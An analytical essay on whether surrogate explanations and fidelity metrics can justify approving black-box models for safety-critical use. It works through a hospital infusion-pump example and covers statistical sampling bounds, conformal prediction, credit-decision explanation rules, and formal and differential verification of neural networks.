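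Doctors can do without explanations, and convincing ones have sometimes led them to harm patients. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, which removes the breast along with the surrounding tissue, because they reasoned that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. It took a series of clinical trials to show that the theory was false. An approver who prefers the less accurate of two diagnostic models because its rules make sense risks similar harm to patients whose disease the model misses.

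Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the general theory behind this position, which they call computational reliabilism. A doctor has good reason to believe a program's output if the program is a reliable process, meaning that it produces trustworthy results most of the time. Four kinds of evidence indicate reliability:

- The developers have compared the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
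- The results reflect core features of the model, not some arbitrary assumption in it.
- Similar programs have a record of success, or failure, in use.
- Experts have assessed the program and accept it.

None of this requires anyone to follow the program's workings. Durán and Jongsma add that an explanatory model only moves the problem, because the user then needs a reason to believe that this model shows how the black box works. They also call the explanatory model itself opaque, which is an exaggeration in the case of a small tree, since anyone can follow the pump's three rules. But they are right that reading the rules doesn't show how they relate to the network.

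Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, similarly argue that current methods are unlikely to give doctors useful reassurance about decisions for individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation instead, including on data from outside the institution that developed the model, and caution against requiring explainability for clinical use. *A Comprehensive Review of Artificial Intelligence for Brain Tumor Analysis* (2026) likewise treats explanation as a tool for debugging, sanity checks and communication with clinicians, and denies that an explanation is in itself evidence that a model is safe to deploy.

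Durán and Jongsma think reliability is necessary for acting on an algorithm's output but not sufficient. They describe an algorithm that detects when premature babies have a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics right away. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and some of the babies would never fall ill. Both groups can trust the prediction, and both can say they are putting safety first. A doctor therefore has to weigh the options in each case. With the infusion pump, a doctor can't do this because the network's output takes effect immediately. The board would have to weigh the options in advance for all patients.

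### What a track record leaves out

A model can be reliable in one place and time and unreliable in another. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) imagine a program that judges the severity of cancer. Some patients live near a toxic factory, and when a scan is unclear, the program correctly treats their zip code as a sign of serious disease. Five years later the factory has closed, but the program still recommends surgery for people who live there. The mistake is hard to notice, because doctors cannot easily tell that a tumour they removed would never have become dangerous. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials would reveal it. They accept the comparison with aspirin up to a point, but note that aspirin's mechanism stays the same, whereas many algorithms change as they take in new data.

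A surrogate could help the hospital learn what the cancer program's reliability depends on, although it would not show that the program is reliable. If a tree extracted from the program split on the patient's zip code, the hospital could change the zip code in the program's input and see whether the diagnosis changed. If it did, the hospital would know that the program's good record depended partly on local conditions and that it should test the program again when the factory closed.

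A program with a good record can still depend on hidden value judgements. In an example from Véliz and colleagues, a program recommends a course of chemotherapy. The recommendation may reflect a view about how much pain a longer life is worth, and neither the doctor nor the patient can tell whether it does. Durán and Jongsma would remedy this by offering patients a choice, for instance by having the program rank several treatments and list their risks. This helps, but the ranking may depend on the same hidden judgement.

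An institution may also owe explanations to the people it makes decisions about. Fleisher holds that someone refused a loan should get the true moral reasons for the refusal. If the lender cites low income, that must be the actual reason. A surrogate can match the black box's output and still give a different reason for it. Leonelli objects on these grounds that a person who disputes a LIME or SHAP explanation is disputing an approximation of the model, built by another system with a different logic. Ploug and Holm (2025) argue more broadly in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests.

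Huang and Grote consider counterfactual explanations, which avoid surrogates. A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the output to change, for example that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned $5,000 more. It is true of the black box because it comes from running the black box on altered inputs. But it may not reveal that the bank had recorded the applicant's debts wrongly, so Huang and Grote propose letting people query the model a limited number of times with changes they choose.

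The duty to give reasons is a serious objection to approving a model on its track record alone. But it is a weak argument for surrogates, because a surrogate's reason satisfies the duty only if someone has checked it against the black box.

### Why a surrogate supports refusal better than approval

The pump's safety property covers every hazardous request, so the network violates it by allowing even one. If the tree indicates that the network would allow a particular hazardous request, the board can run the network on that request. If the network allows the dose, the board has proof of a flaw, however faithful the tree is, because the evidence is the network's own output. If the network blocks the dose, the suspicion was unfounded, as it was for the toy Pong tree, whose faulty paddle movements the network did not share.

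A surrogate tree that looks sound gives the board no specific problem to test for in the network, and it is not evidence of how the network behaves where the two disagree. An imperfect surrogate can therefore help an approver find a sound reason to refuse a model, but a surrogate that shows no problems is not enough to justify approving one.

A case from the 1990s shows how a readable model can expose a defect. Researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. A neural network was the most accurate. Another model consisted of readable rules, one of which said that asthma lowered a patient's risk. This pattern did exist in the records, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept more of them alive. But a hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to treat at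 home might have sent home the people who most needed intensive care.

The researchers had fitted the rules to the records and not to the network, so the rules were not a surrogate, but they served the same purpose. They suggested a test that anyone could run on the network, which was to check whether its risk estimate falls when the same patient has asthma. The network did rank patients with asthma as lower risk, and the researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. The case against the network depended on its intended use, because its low estimate for these patients was right as a forecast of who would die under the usual care.

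Checking the black box also protects good models. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* warns that clinicians may wrongly dismiss a model when its explanation conflicts with their medical knowledge. The explanation may misrepresent the model, or the model may have found something clinicians did not know. If the developer refuses to let the approver run the black box, the approver cannot tell whether the model is at fault. The approver can still reasonably withhold approval, because the developer is responsible for showing that the model is reliable.

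A surrogate used to find flaws need not be very faithful, as long as its suggestions are easy to check. Several inconsistent explanations may even be better than one. Sullivan considers combining LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations, each of which captures a different aspect of the black box. She says that they are difficult to weigh when they conflict, and that ordinary users may find several explanations confusing. An engineer looking for flaws can avoid weighing conflicting explanations by testing every suggestion on the black box.

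### When finding no flaw counts as evidence

A search that finds nothing is good evidence only if it would probably have found a flaw that was there. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the black box has a certain flaw, and d the probability that the search would detect the flaw if it existed. Assume that the approver checks every suspicion on the black box, so that false alarms drop out. After a search that finds nothing, the probability of the flaw is:

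p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

Suppose the board thinks there is a 20% chance that the pump's network has a certain flaw. If reading the tree would reveal the flaw nine times out of ten, finding no sign of it reduces the probability to about 2.4%. If reading the tree would reveal it only one time in ten, the probability falls only to about 18.4%.

A developer can estimate d by training several networks to have known faults, extracting a tree from each by the usual procedure, and giving the trees to reviewers who do not know what the faults are. Ribeiro and colleagues ran roughly this kind of experiment with the husky classifier. They chose the training pictures so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then showed the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 of the students mentioned snow as something the classifier might be using, and 25 did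 afterwards.

Such experiments seem to be rare in medicine. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a 2026 review, found no study that had comprehensively validated its explanations with clinicians. The studies it covered generally did not test whether explanations changed clinicians' decisions or made their diagnoses more accurate. Without such results, an approver has little basis for estimating d.

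The students' success is also weak evidence that explanations reveal rare flaws, because the snow affected every picture of a wolf. Extraction procedures are designed to find surrogates that agree with the black box as often as possible, and a rare flaw hardly affects agreement. If the pump's network wrongly allowed 5 of the 10,000 logged requests, a tree that blocked them would lose only 0.05 percentage points of fidelity. A manufacturer that wanted a short tree would have no reason to add a rule for them, so a clinician could read the tree carefully and never suspect the flaw.

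A common flaw in the network is much more likely to show up in the tree. Suppose that 800 of the logged requests would have taken the patient above the four-hour maximum, and the tree blocks all of them. The tree and the network disagree on only 200 requests in the whole log, so the network must have blocked at least 600 of the 800. The board can conclude that the network does not simply ignore the maximum. It cannot reason in the same way about the hazardous requests, because there are only 100 of them, fewer than the number of disagreements.

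## What a measured rate of agreement shows

Fidelity reveals little about the 100 hazardous requests because it is an average, and its value depends on which requests the developer includes. The share of matching outputs in a test is an estimate of this quantity:

fidelity = probability that E(x) = B(x), for an input x drawn at random from D

D is the distribution of inputs, meaning how often each kind of input occurs. Two developers who test the same tree against the same network on different distributions can honestly report different figures. If the inputs fall into groups, the overall figure is a weighted average:

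fidelity = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Here w₁ is the first group's share of the inputs, f₁ is the fidelity within that group, and so on. A group that makes up 1% of the inputs can lower the overall fidelity by at most one percentage point, even if the two models never agree on inputs in that group.

### The pump's 200 disagreements

Suppose the tree blocks 1,000 of the 10,000 logged requests, including all 100 hazardous ones. Either of the two networks in the table would produce the manufacturer's fidelity of 98%.

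| Logged requests | Safe network | Unsafe network |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous: tree blocks, network allows | 0 | 100 |
| Not hazardous: tree blocks, network allows | 100 | 0 |
| Not hazardous: tree allows, network blocks | 100 | 100 |
| Total disagreements | 200 | 200 |

The manufacturer's submission fits both networks equally well, so the board cannot work out from it which one the pump contains.

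A more detailed measure of fidelity does not necessarily help. In some experiments, Poyiadzi and colleagues report two rates instead of one: the share of the black box's positive outputs that the surrogate reproduces, and the share of its negative outputs. For both networks in the table, the tree reproduces 900 of the network's 1,000 refusals (90%) and 8,900 of its 9,000 permissions (98.9%). The board has to sort the requests by how dangerous they are, and neither model's output shows that.

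If the models disagree on a share δ of all inputs and a critical group makes up a share h of them, the models can disagree on as much as δ/h of that group, capped at 100%. For the pump, δ is 2% and h is 1%, so the models could disagree on every hazardous request. Raising the fidelity to 99.5% would guarantee only that the network blocked at least half of the hazardous requests.

Moving the pump to another ward would also change its fidelity, even if the manufacturer altered neither network. Suppose one request in ten on the new ward is hazardous, and the models agree as often as before within each group. The safe network's fidelity then rises to 98.2%, while the unsafe network's falls to 89.1%.

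### Testing the dangerous cases separately

The board can learn far more by running the network on hazardous requests alone. If the true rate of disagreement is δ, the probability that n independent draws contain no disagreement is (1 − δ)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for δ gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

δ ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an explanation agrees with the model on all n cases in a random sample, the 95% upper bound on the true rate of disagreement is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than the bound, a sample with no disagreements would turn up less than 5% of the time. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With no disagreements, the bound is about 3% for a sample of 100 and 0.1% for a sample of 3,000. One disagreement raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

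If the pump's network blocks all 100 hazardous requests, the board can rule out the unsafe network in the table. It can also be 95% confident that the network would allow no more than about 3% of future hazardous requests, provided that the 100 are a random sample of them. Since hazardous requests make up 1% of the total, that is at most about 3 hazardous requests allowed in every 10,000 requests. The board would have to run the network on 10,000 unselected requests to get the same bound. Testing only hazardous requests reduces the number of runs but not the clinicians' work, since they still had to review the whole log to find the 100. A simulator could generate hazardous requests with less work, but the bound would then apply to the simulator's mix of hazards, which may differ from the hospital's.

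This test does not involve the tree. The correct response to a hazardous request is to block it, so the board can compare the network's answer with that. The tree becomes useful for requests that nobody has reviewed. Whenever the network allows a hazardous request, either the tree allows it too or the tree blocks it and the network does not. It follows that:

P(hazard, and B allows) ≤ P(hazard, and E allows) + P(E blocks, and B allows)

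The board can assess the first term on the right by examining the tree. To assess the second, it can run the tree on millions of simulated requests, then run the network on a sample of those the tree blocks. Cases where the network is more cautious than the tree do not count against the network.

The 3/n rule requires independent draws, and a hundred hazardous requests from eight patients don't qualify, because a network that misjudges one of a patient's requests may well misjudge that patient's others. The test requests also have to be new to the manufacturer. If the manufacturer retrains the network until it passes on requests it had failed, the clean result is little evidence of how it will handle new ones. A manufacturer who knows the test requests can also tune the tree to score well on them. Finally, no sample, however large, brings the bound down to zero. A safety property forbids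 even one violation, so only a proof could show that it holds for requests outside the sample.

### Fidelity over repeated decisions

Everything so far concerns one decision at a time. For a policy, the approver wants to know how likely something is to happen over a whole run, such as a crash at any point during a flight. Suppose that E and B are both deterministic, so that each always gives the same action in the same state. Let ε be the share of the states B visits over T steps in which E would act differently, averaged over many runs. The probability of any outcome then differs between the two policies by at most Tε. The derivation has four steps:

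1. Start E and B in the same state and expose them to the same chance events, such as the same gusts of wind.
2. The two runs are identical until B reaches a state in which E would act differently.
3. The probability that B reaches such a state at some point is at most the sum of the probabilities for the individual steps, which is Tε.
4. In all other runs, E and B do exactly the same things, so any given outcome happens to both or to neither.

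At a fidelity of 98%, ε is 0.02. Over 100 steps, the bound Tε is 2, which is useless because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. To limit the difference to 0.001 over 100 steps, a developer would need an ε of 0.00001. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes about 300,000 independent samples with no disagreements.

A better derivation could not remove the factor of T from the bound. In the corridor example of Bastani and colleagues, the copy that always walks left disagrees with the original at only one of T steps, so ε is 1/T and the bound is 1. The actual difference is also 1, because the original always gets the large reward and the copy never does.

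Successive states in a run resemble each other, so to get 300,000 independent samples a developer would have to take one state from each of 300,000 runs. The developer needs far fewer runs if each whole run counts as one sample. Let q be the probability that a run contains at least one disagreement. Steps 2 and 4 show that outcomes differ in probability by at most q. If 3,000 independent runs contain no disagreement, q is at most 0.001 with 95% confidence.

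The approver could also check those 3,000 runs directly for violations, without using the surrogate. If there are none, the probability that B violates the safety property in a run is at most 0.001, the same bound as before. This test is easier to pass, because B can behave safely without copying E. Comparing B with E is worthwhile mainly when harm is hard to recognise in a run, or when the approver cares about many outcomes. If the comparison finds no disagreements, every property verified for E also holds for B, except with a probability of at most 0.001 per run. This includes properties that nobody had thought of at the time of the test. Farooq and Iqbal, for instance, verified 18 properties of the trees they extracted from drone policies. But even their larger trees had a fidelity of only 97.9%. If that rate held on the networks' own runs, Tε would exceed 1 after 48 steps, even for a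 single drone.

### Where the test states come from

The derivation concerns states that B reaches when B is in control. A log from some other controller may not contain them. Suppose the manufacturer recorded its log on an older pump that made every patient wait 20 minutes between doses, so no patient in the log has had two doses within 10 minutes. The tree and the network might both allow a second dose after 10 minutes, and so agree on every request in the log. That second dose would put the patient in a state that the log does not contain, where the network might allow a third dose that the tree would block, even if fidelity on the log were perfect.

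Runs of E would work as well as runs of B, because the two policies take the same actions until they first disagree. Runs of B are more practical because the hospital can keep collecting them once the pump is in use. Training data, a predecessor's logs and states an engineer made up do not meet the condition.

Conditions can also change after the test. Suppose the pump's network overlooks slow breathing caused by another sedative, and patients with this problem make only one request in 100,000. A sample of 3,000 requests would have about a 3% chance of including one of theirs. If the sample showed no disagreements, it would give a bound of 0.1%. But if the hospital then starts prescribing the sedative widely, these patients might make one request in 100. The network would then disagree with the tree on at least 1% of requests, ten times the bound. If no kind of input becomes more than r times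 as common, the rate of disagreement grows at most r-fold, but here r is 1,000. No such limit applies if the network starts receiving inputs that never occurred before.

### Surrogates with statistical guarantees

Vidal and Ferry note that there are options between agreement on a finite set of points and agreement everywhere. Some researchers attach a statistical guarantee to the surrogate. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) points out that if a second model is trained to predict the surrogate's errors, nothing guarantees that the second model is right either. Conformal prediction avoids this problem by measuring the surrogate's errors on data not used to fit it.

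Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, apply the method to whole runs of a system:

1. They write the safety property as a formula that gives each run a margin, which is positive if the run satisfies the property and negative if it does not.
2. They draw starting conditions at random from a distribution that the user supplies, simulate a run for each, and record its margin.
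3. They use half of the runs to fit a surrogate that predicts the margin from the starting conditions.
4. They compare the surrogate's predictions with the true margins of the other half, and choose a distance d that covers about 95% of the errors.

The margin of a new run then has at least a 95% chance of lying within d of the prediction. With 50 runs in the second half, d is the 49th smallest error. If the new run comes from the same source as those 50, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 51, so the chance that it is no larger than d is 49 in 51, or about 96%. This holds even if the surrogate is poor, but d will then be large.

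If the lowest prediction for a range of starting conditions is still positive after subtracting d, Fan and colleagues label the range safe. If the highest prediction is still negative after adding d, they label the range unsafe. Otherwise they split the range and repeat the procedure on each part. They tried this on a neural network that keeps a car in its lane, to check whether the car would settle close to the centre line within two seconds and stay there. They labelled 77% of the range of starting conditions safe and 22% unsafe, and left less than 1% undecided.

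The surrogate in this method predicts how safe a run will be, whereas the pump's tree predicts which action the network will take. People don't need to be able to read the surrogate. Every simulation runs the network itself, so the guarantee applies to the deployed model. The method gives an approver evidence of safety but doesn't explain the network's actions.

*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) describes the guarantee of conformal prediction as valid for any model and any sample size, as long as the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. A change in the mix of patients breaks this assumption, just as it breaks the 3/n rule.

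A sample can also be too small to support the guarantee. Fan and colleagues tested a simulated artificial pancreas with 10 runs per region, which leaves five for calibration. For a 95% guarantee, their rule requires the sixth smallest of five errors, which does not exist. Five calibration runs can support a guarantee of at most 5 in 6, or 83%. For a patient who eats five meals a day, they labelled the whole range of meal times and sizes safe with 95% confidence, but their direct sampling found 6.6% of it unsafe.

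Even with enough data, the 95% coverage is an average over possible calibration samples, and an approver has only one. With 50 calibration runs, there is about a 3% chance that the interval will cover less than 90% of future runs. The 95% is also an average over inputs. *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation* (2026) states that conformal methods cannot guarantee coverage for a particular input without further assumptions. If 1% of the pump's requests are hazardous, a predictor could be wrong about all of them and still stay within its 5% error allowance. As with fidelity, the remedy is to calibrate on hazardous cases separately.

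Car designers use such intervals more cautiously. *Surrogate Assisted Pedestrian Protection Design via a Foundation Model Orchestrated Workflow* (2026) describes a surrogate that predicts pedestrian injuries from a car's shape in milliseconds, while the full simulation takes hours. Designers use the surrogate's 95% intervals to find designs close to a safety threshold, then return selected designs to the full simulation to determine whether they are safe.

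### Certified regions around one explanation

Another kind of guarantee covers how far the explanation of a single decision applies to nearby inputs. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, look for the largest box around an input within which the explanation's fidelity stays above a chosen threshold. For a patient whose breathing rate is 12, the box might extend from 10 to 14, with a similar range for every other feature. Their algorithm queries the model at points inside a candidate box. If it finds no point where fidelity is below the threshold, it tries a larger box; otherwise it tries a smaller one.

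The queries could miss a pocket of low fidelity. If the algorithm picks Q points uniformly at random and the pocket fills a share F of the box, the probability of missing it is at most e^(−QF). This is the 3/n rule in another form, since the bound is about 5% when F is 3/Q. A thousand queries would probably find a pocket that fills 0.3% of the box.

With many features, however, a pocket can have a tiny volume without being narrow. A pocket half as wide as the box in each of 20 features fills less than a millionth of it, and a thousand random queries would almost certainly miss it. Dhurandhar and colleagues therefore developed an adaptive version that concentrates its queries around the worst points found so far. This helps if fidelity declines gradually towards the pocket, but not if it drops suddenly at the edge. The certificate also covers a region of possible inputs rather than a sample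 of patients, so it does not show how often the explanation will be right in a hospital.

### What an auditor can learn from local explanations

These guarantees all come from running the black box on further inputs. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask what an auditor can conclude from the explanation of a single decision, without any further inputs. The auditor starts with a class of models that the black box might belong to, such as all decision trees. Seeing one output rules out the trees that give a different output for that input. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it rules out enough of the remaining trees that those left are less able to match random labels on a sample of inputs.

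Günther and colleagues prove that many popular explanations fail this test when the class is large. SHAP values are uninformative if the black box could be a decision tree of any depth. The values for one patient depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with that patient. A deep enough tree can isolate any finite set of other patients in boxes too small to affect either, and give those patients any output. An auditor who knows the SHAP values for one patient therefore cannot rule out any pattern of outputs for the others. The researchers add that neither having many such explanations nor having an honest developer helps.

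Explanations become informative if the auditor knows that the model is simple, for example a tree of limited depth, or has a guarantee that the explanation is stable, meaning that it changes only slowly as the input changes. Günther and colleagues prove that a stability guarantee makes gradient explanations, which measure how quickly the output changes with each feature, informative for any differentiable model whose gradients are bounded. They conclude that without one of these assurances, current local explanations are hard to regard as suitable for audits, regulation or high-risk uses, including under the European Union's AI Act.

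Their result for rules applies most closely to the pump. A rule such as "if the breathing rate is below the limit, the network blocks the dose" is informative if it holds without exception, however complicated the network is. If it holds for 98% of the requests it covers, it is uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, because any given request could be an exception. The same argument applies to a global surrogate with a fidelity of 98%.

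"Uninformative" is a strong word here, because the board would still learn that the network blocks 98% of the requests the rule covers, which helps estimate how often nurses will have to intervene. But it would not learn which requests are the exceptions. The theorems also allow for every model in a very large class, including trees that no training procedure would produce. Real networks may be regular enough for local explanations to carry over to similar inputs, and the students who spotted the snow behind the wolves did learn something true from LIME. But an auditor who relies on such regularity needs evidence of it. Günther and colleagues leave open how simple a model has to be before its explanations are useful in practice.

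### A demand that lenders validate their approximations

US regulators have applied a similar standard to lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant its specific principal reasons. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied this duty to black-box models in Circular 2022-03, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions*. A lender could not excuse itself by saying its model was too complicated to understand. In an endnote, the CFPB added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of the approximations, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models".

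The circular did not specify a method of validation, and overall fidelity would be a poor one. If a lender refuses 10% of applicants and its surrogate has a fidelity of 98%, the surrogate might approve up to a fifth of the people the lender refused, and it cannot supply a reason for refusing them. Even where the surrogate also refuses, it may do so because of a different factor. The circular quoted the official interpretation of Regulation B, which requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. That standard applies to each applicant, so an average over all applicants cannot show that a lender meets it.

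The CFPB withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page, in a notice that also withdrew 66 other guidance documents. In the notice, the CFPB did not dispute what the documents said, according to a summary by the National Consumer Law Center, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The CFPB said the withdrawals were not necessarily final, as the US Small Business Administration reported in *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025).

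The Act itself still requires lenders to give reasons. The CFPB has since revised Regulation B, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig lists the core changes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. They concern discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programs, not the duty to explain a refusal. A lender that takes its reasons from a surrogate is therefore still responsible for their accuracy, although the guidance that expressly required it to validate the surrogate no longer applies.

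## Proved limits on how far the model departs from its surrogate

Comparing a model with its surrogate on a sample of inputs can always miss a disagreement elsewhere. Formal verification can rule out disagreements within a stated region of inputs. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that a test checks one input, whereas verification proves that a property holds for every input in the region or finds an input that violates it.

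The surrogate and the black box do not have to agree exactly for such a proof to help. Suppose that each of them outputs a number, such as a force. In this section, δ is a distance rather than a share of inputs. It is a limit that the gap between the two outputs never exceeds anywhere in the region:

|E(x) − B(x)| ≤ δ for every x in the region

An engineer can then carry safety over from E to B in three steps:

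1. Prove that the limit δ holds throughout the region.
2. Prove that the system stays safe, and stays inside the region, even if every output of E is off by as much as δ in either direction.
3. Observe that B's output always equals E's output plus some error of at most δ, so B is one of the cases that step 2 covers.

### A one-dimensional example

Take a system whose state is a single number x. At each step the controller chooses a number u, and the next state is x′ = x + u. The system is safe as long as x stays between −1 and 1. The surrogate is u = −0.5x, which halves the distance to zero at every step. With an error e in the surrogate's output, the next state is:

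x′ = x − 0.5x + e = 0.5x + e

If x is between −1 and 1, then 0.5x is between −0.5 and 0.5, so an error of at most 0.5 in either direction leaves x′ between −1 and 1. Any network whose output stays within 0.5 of the surrogate's on this interval therefore keeps x in the interval, however complicated the network is.

An interval like this one is an invariant, a set of safe states that the system cannot leave under a given policy once inside. The same reasoning applies at each step, so the guarantee holds for any number of steps, whereas the limit from sampled agreement gets weaker with every step. The network's behaviour outside the interval does not matter, because the state never gets there.

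The limit cannot be looser than 0.5. A network that was off by 0.6 at x = 1 might output 0.1 where the surrogate outputs −0.5, and the state would move to 1.1. But a network can exceed the limit and still be safe. The output of a network that computes u = −1.5x differs from the surrogate's by 1 at x = 1, which is twice the limit. The next state is −0.5x, so this network also halves the distance to zero at every step, but the state alternates between positive and negative. If a network exceeds the limit, an engineer needs another way to show that it is safe, such as a runtime check that requires no such limit.

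A smaller δ gives a stronger result. With δ = 0.1, a system that starts at x = 1 is within 0.6 of zero after one step, 0.4 after two and 0.3 after three, and it eventually stays within about 0.2.

To establish δ, the engineer has to know something about the network besides its outputs at a few points. Suppose the engineer knows that the network's output never changes by more than 2 for each unit of change in x. The surrogate's output changes by 0.5 per unit, so the gap between them changes by at most 2.5 per unit. The engineer compares the two at 11 points from −1 to 1, spaced 0.2 apart, and the largest gap is 0.2. Every other x is within 0.1 of one of these points, so the gap there is at most:

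0.2 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.45

This is below 0.5, which completes the proof. The proof extends the eleven comparisons to every input by using a limit on how fast the network's output can change, called a Lipschitz constant. Without that limit, the comparisons would show very little. Engineers calculate the limit from the network's weights, so an approver who can only send the network inputs and read its outputs cannot check it.

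The result is a proof about the network that uses the surrogate as a step, so an approver who will consider only the deployed model can accept it without reading the surrogate or finding it convincing. The surrogate splits the work in two. Engineers use its simple formula to reason about how the system moves over time, and they analyze the network's weights only to find one number, the limit on how far the network departs from the surrogate. If they can prove the network safe directly, they don't need the surrogate.

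### Polynomials with a proved error

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *ReachNN*, apply this argument to neural networks that control physical systems, with a polynomial as the surrogate. Their method repeats four steps each time the controller acts:

1. Take the set of states that the system could be in at that moment.
2. Run the network on a grid of points in that set and build a polynomial from its outputs.
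3. Divide the set into small boxes, measure the gap between network and polynomial at the centre of each box, and add an allowance for how much the gap could grow towards the edges.
4. Compute every state that the system could reach next under the polynomial plus or minus the largest of these gaps.

The allowance in the third step comes from the Lipschitz constant, as in the one-dimensional example. Using smaller boxes brings the proved limit closer to the true gap, but checking takes longer because there are more boxes.

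Huang and colleagues tried the method on 24 controllers for six small systems, each with two to four state variables. The networks had three or four layers, with 20 or 100 neurons in each hidden layer. For 16 of the controllers, they proved that the system would be in its target region after a set number of control steps, between 5 and 60. These proofs took from just under 2 minutes to almost 3 hours, and one unsuccessful attempt took 9 hours. Each proof covers only its set number of steps, unlike an invariant, which holds at every later step.

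The computation required rises steeply with the number of inputs. If the engineer divides each input's range into 100 parts, there are 10,000 boxes for two inputs, 100 million for four and 10²⁰ for ten. Huang and colleagues note that the size of the polynomial also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The method would be of little use for an infusion pump whose network takes in a dozen vital signs and recent doses.

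Networks are also hard to analyze when a small change in input can greatly change their output. Huang and colleagues tested one that balanced a pendulum on a cart, and its Lipschitz constant could be as high as 874.5. After ten control steps, the computed set of states was too large to be useful. They then trained a second network to imitate the first, with a penalty for steepness, which lowered the upper bound on the constant to 14.7 and made the analysis much more precise. But the improved analysis applies only to the second network, so a developer who wanted to rely on it would have to deploy that one.

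Other methods approximate the network one layer at a time. *POLAR* (2021) contrasts both approaches with older ones that compute only the range of the network's outputs. In the one-dimensional example, the surrogate's output ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 when x is between −1 and 1. A method that used only this range would have to allow for an output of 0.5 at x = 1, which would move the state to 1.5. The system is safe because the output is negative whenever x is positive, which the range alone does not show.

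### Proving that two models make the same decision

Many black boxes choose between a few options instead of outputting a force. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways two networks can be equivalent over a region. Their numerical outputs can stay within a fixed distance of each other, or they can always give the highest score to the same option. For networks made of standard components, finding a violation of either property is NP-complete, and the time known methods take grows exponentially with the size of the networks in the worst case.

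Analysing the two networks separately and subtracting the results exaggerates the gap between them. Suppose one network multiplies its input by 2 and the other by 1.9, and the input lies between −10 and 10. The first output is between −20 and 20, and the second is between −19 and 19. Judging by these ranges alone, the outputs could be 39 apart. But both networks receive the same input, so the gap is 0.1 times the size of that input and never exceeds 1.

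Differential verification avoids the exaggeration by following the gap itself through both networks, layer by layer. If a neuron in the first network multiplies a value x by w₁, and its counterpart in the second multiplies a value y by w₂, the new gap is:

w₁x − w₂y = w₁(x − y) + (w₁ − w₂)y

The first term is the gap from earlier layers, scaled up or down, and the second comes from the difference between the weights. If the weights are similar, both terms stay small. VeryDiff, a tool built by Teuber and colleagues, works this way. On networks that sort particle collisions at the physics laboratory CERN, it was typically more than 300 times as fast as a leading general-purpose verifier.

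The speed of differential verification depends on the two networks having the same number of layers and similar weights. It therefore suits a developer who has trimmed or retrained a network and wants to keep using an earlier proof. It can also handle some changes to a network's components. For example, *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) extends VeryDiff to prove a limit on how far a network departs from the original when polynomials replace its activation functions, the nonlinear steps between layers. A decision tree has no layers or weights to match with a network's, so the technique does not apply to surrogates that people can read.

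Even for two similar networks, a small gap in scores does not guarantee the same decision. Where the first network's two highest scores are almost tied, the slightest difference can reverse their order. Teuber and colleagues found that differential verification did not help to prove identical decisions, and they argue that the problem is fundamental. They propose a weaker property, which requires the second network to make the same decision only where the first is confident. If the first network gives an option a confidence of c, that option's score must lead every other by at least:

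ln(c ÷ (1 − c))

When the first network is 90% confident, its top score leads every other score by at least 2.2. If no score differs by more than 1 between the two networks, that lead can shrink by at most 2, so the second network must choose the same option. VeryDiff proved this weaker property in more than four times as many test problems as the general-purpose verifier did.

Teuber and colleagues add that it is usually impossible to prove that a network and its trimmed version make identical decisions over a large part of the input space, because trimming always changes some decisions. A small tree resembles a network much less than the trimmed version does, so the tree and the network almost certainly disagree somewhere in any large region. If they do, no amount of computing can prove that they always agree there.

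As long as the tree's rules cover every hazardous request, the hospital board needs proof only that the pump's network blocks every dose that the tree blocks. Each of the tree's two blocking rules defines a region of inputs. The first region contains every request from a patient whose breathing rate is below the limit, whatever the other inputs are. An engineer can use a verifier to try to prove that the network blocks every request in each region. These are ordinary verification problems about the network alone, and the tree is needed only to state them. If the verifier finds a request in either region that the network allows, a clinician can judge whether that request is dangerous.

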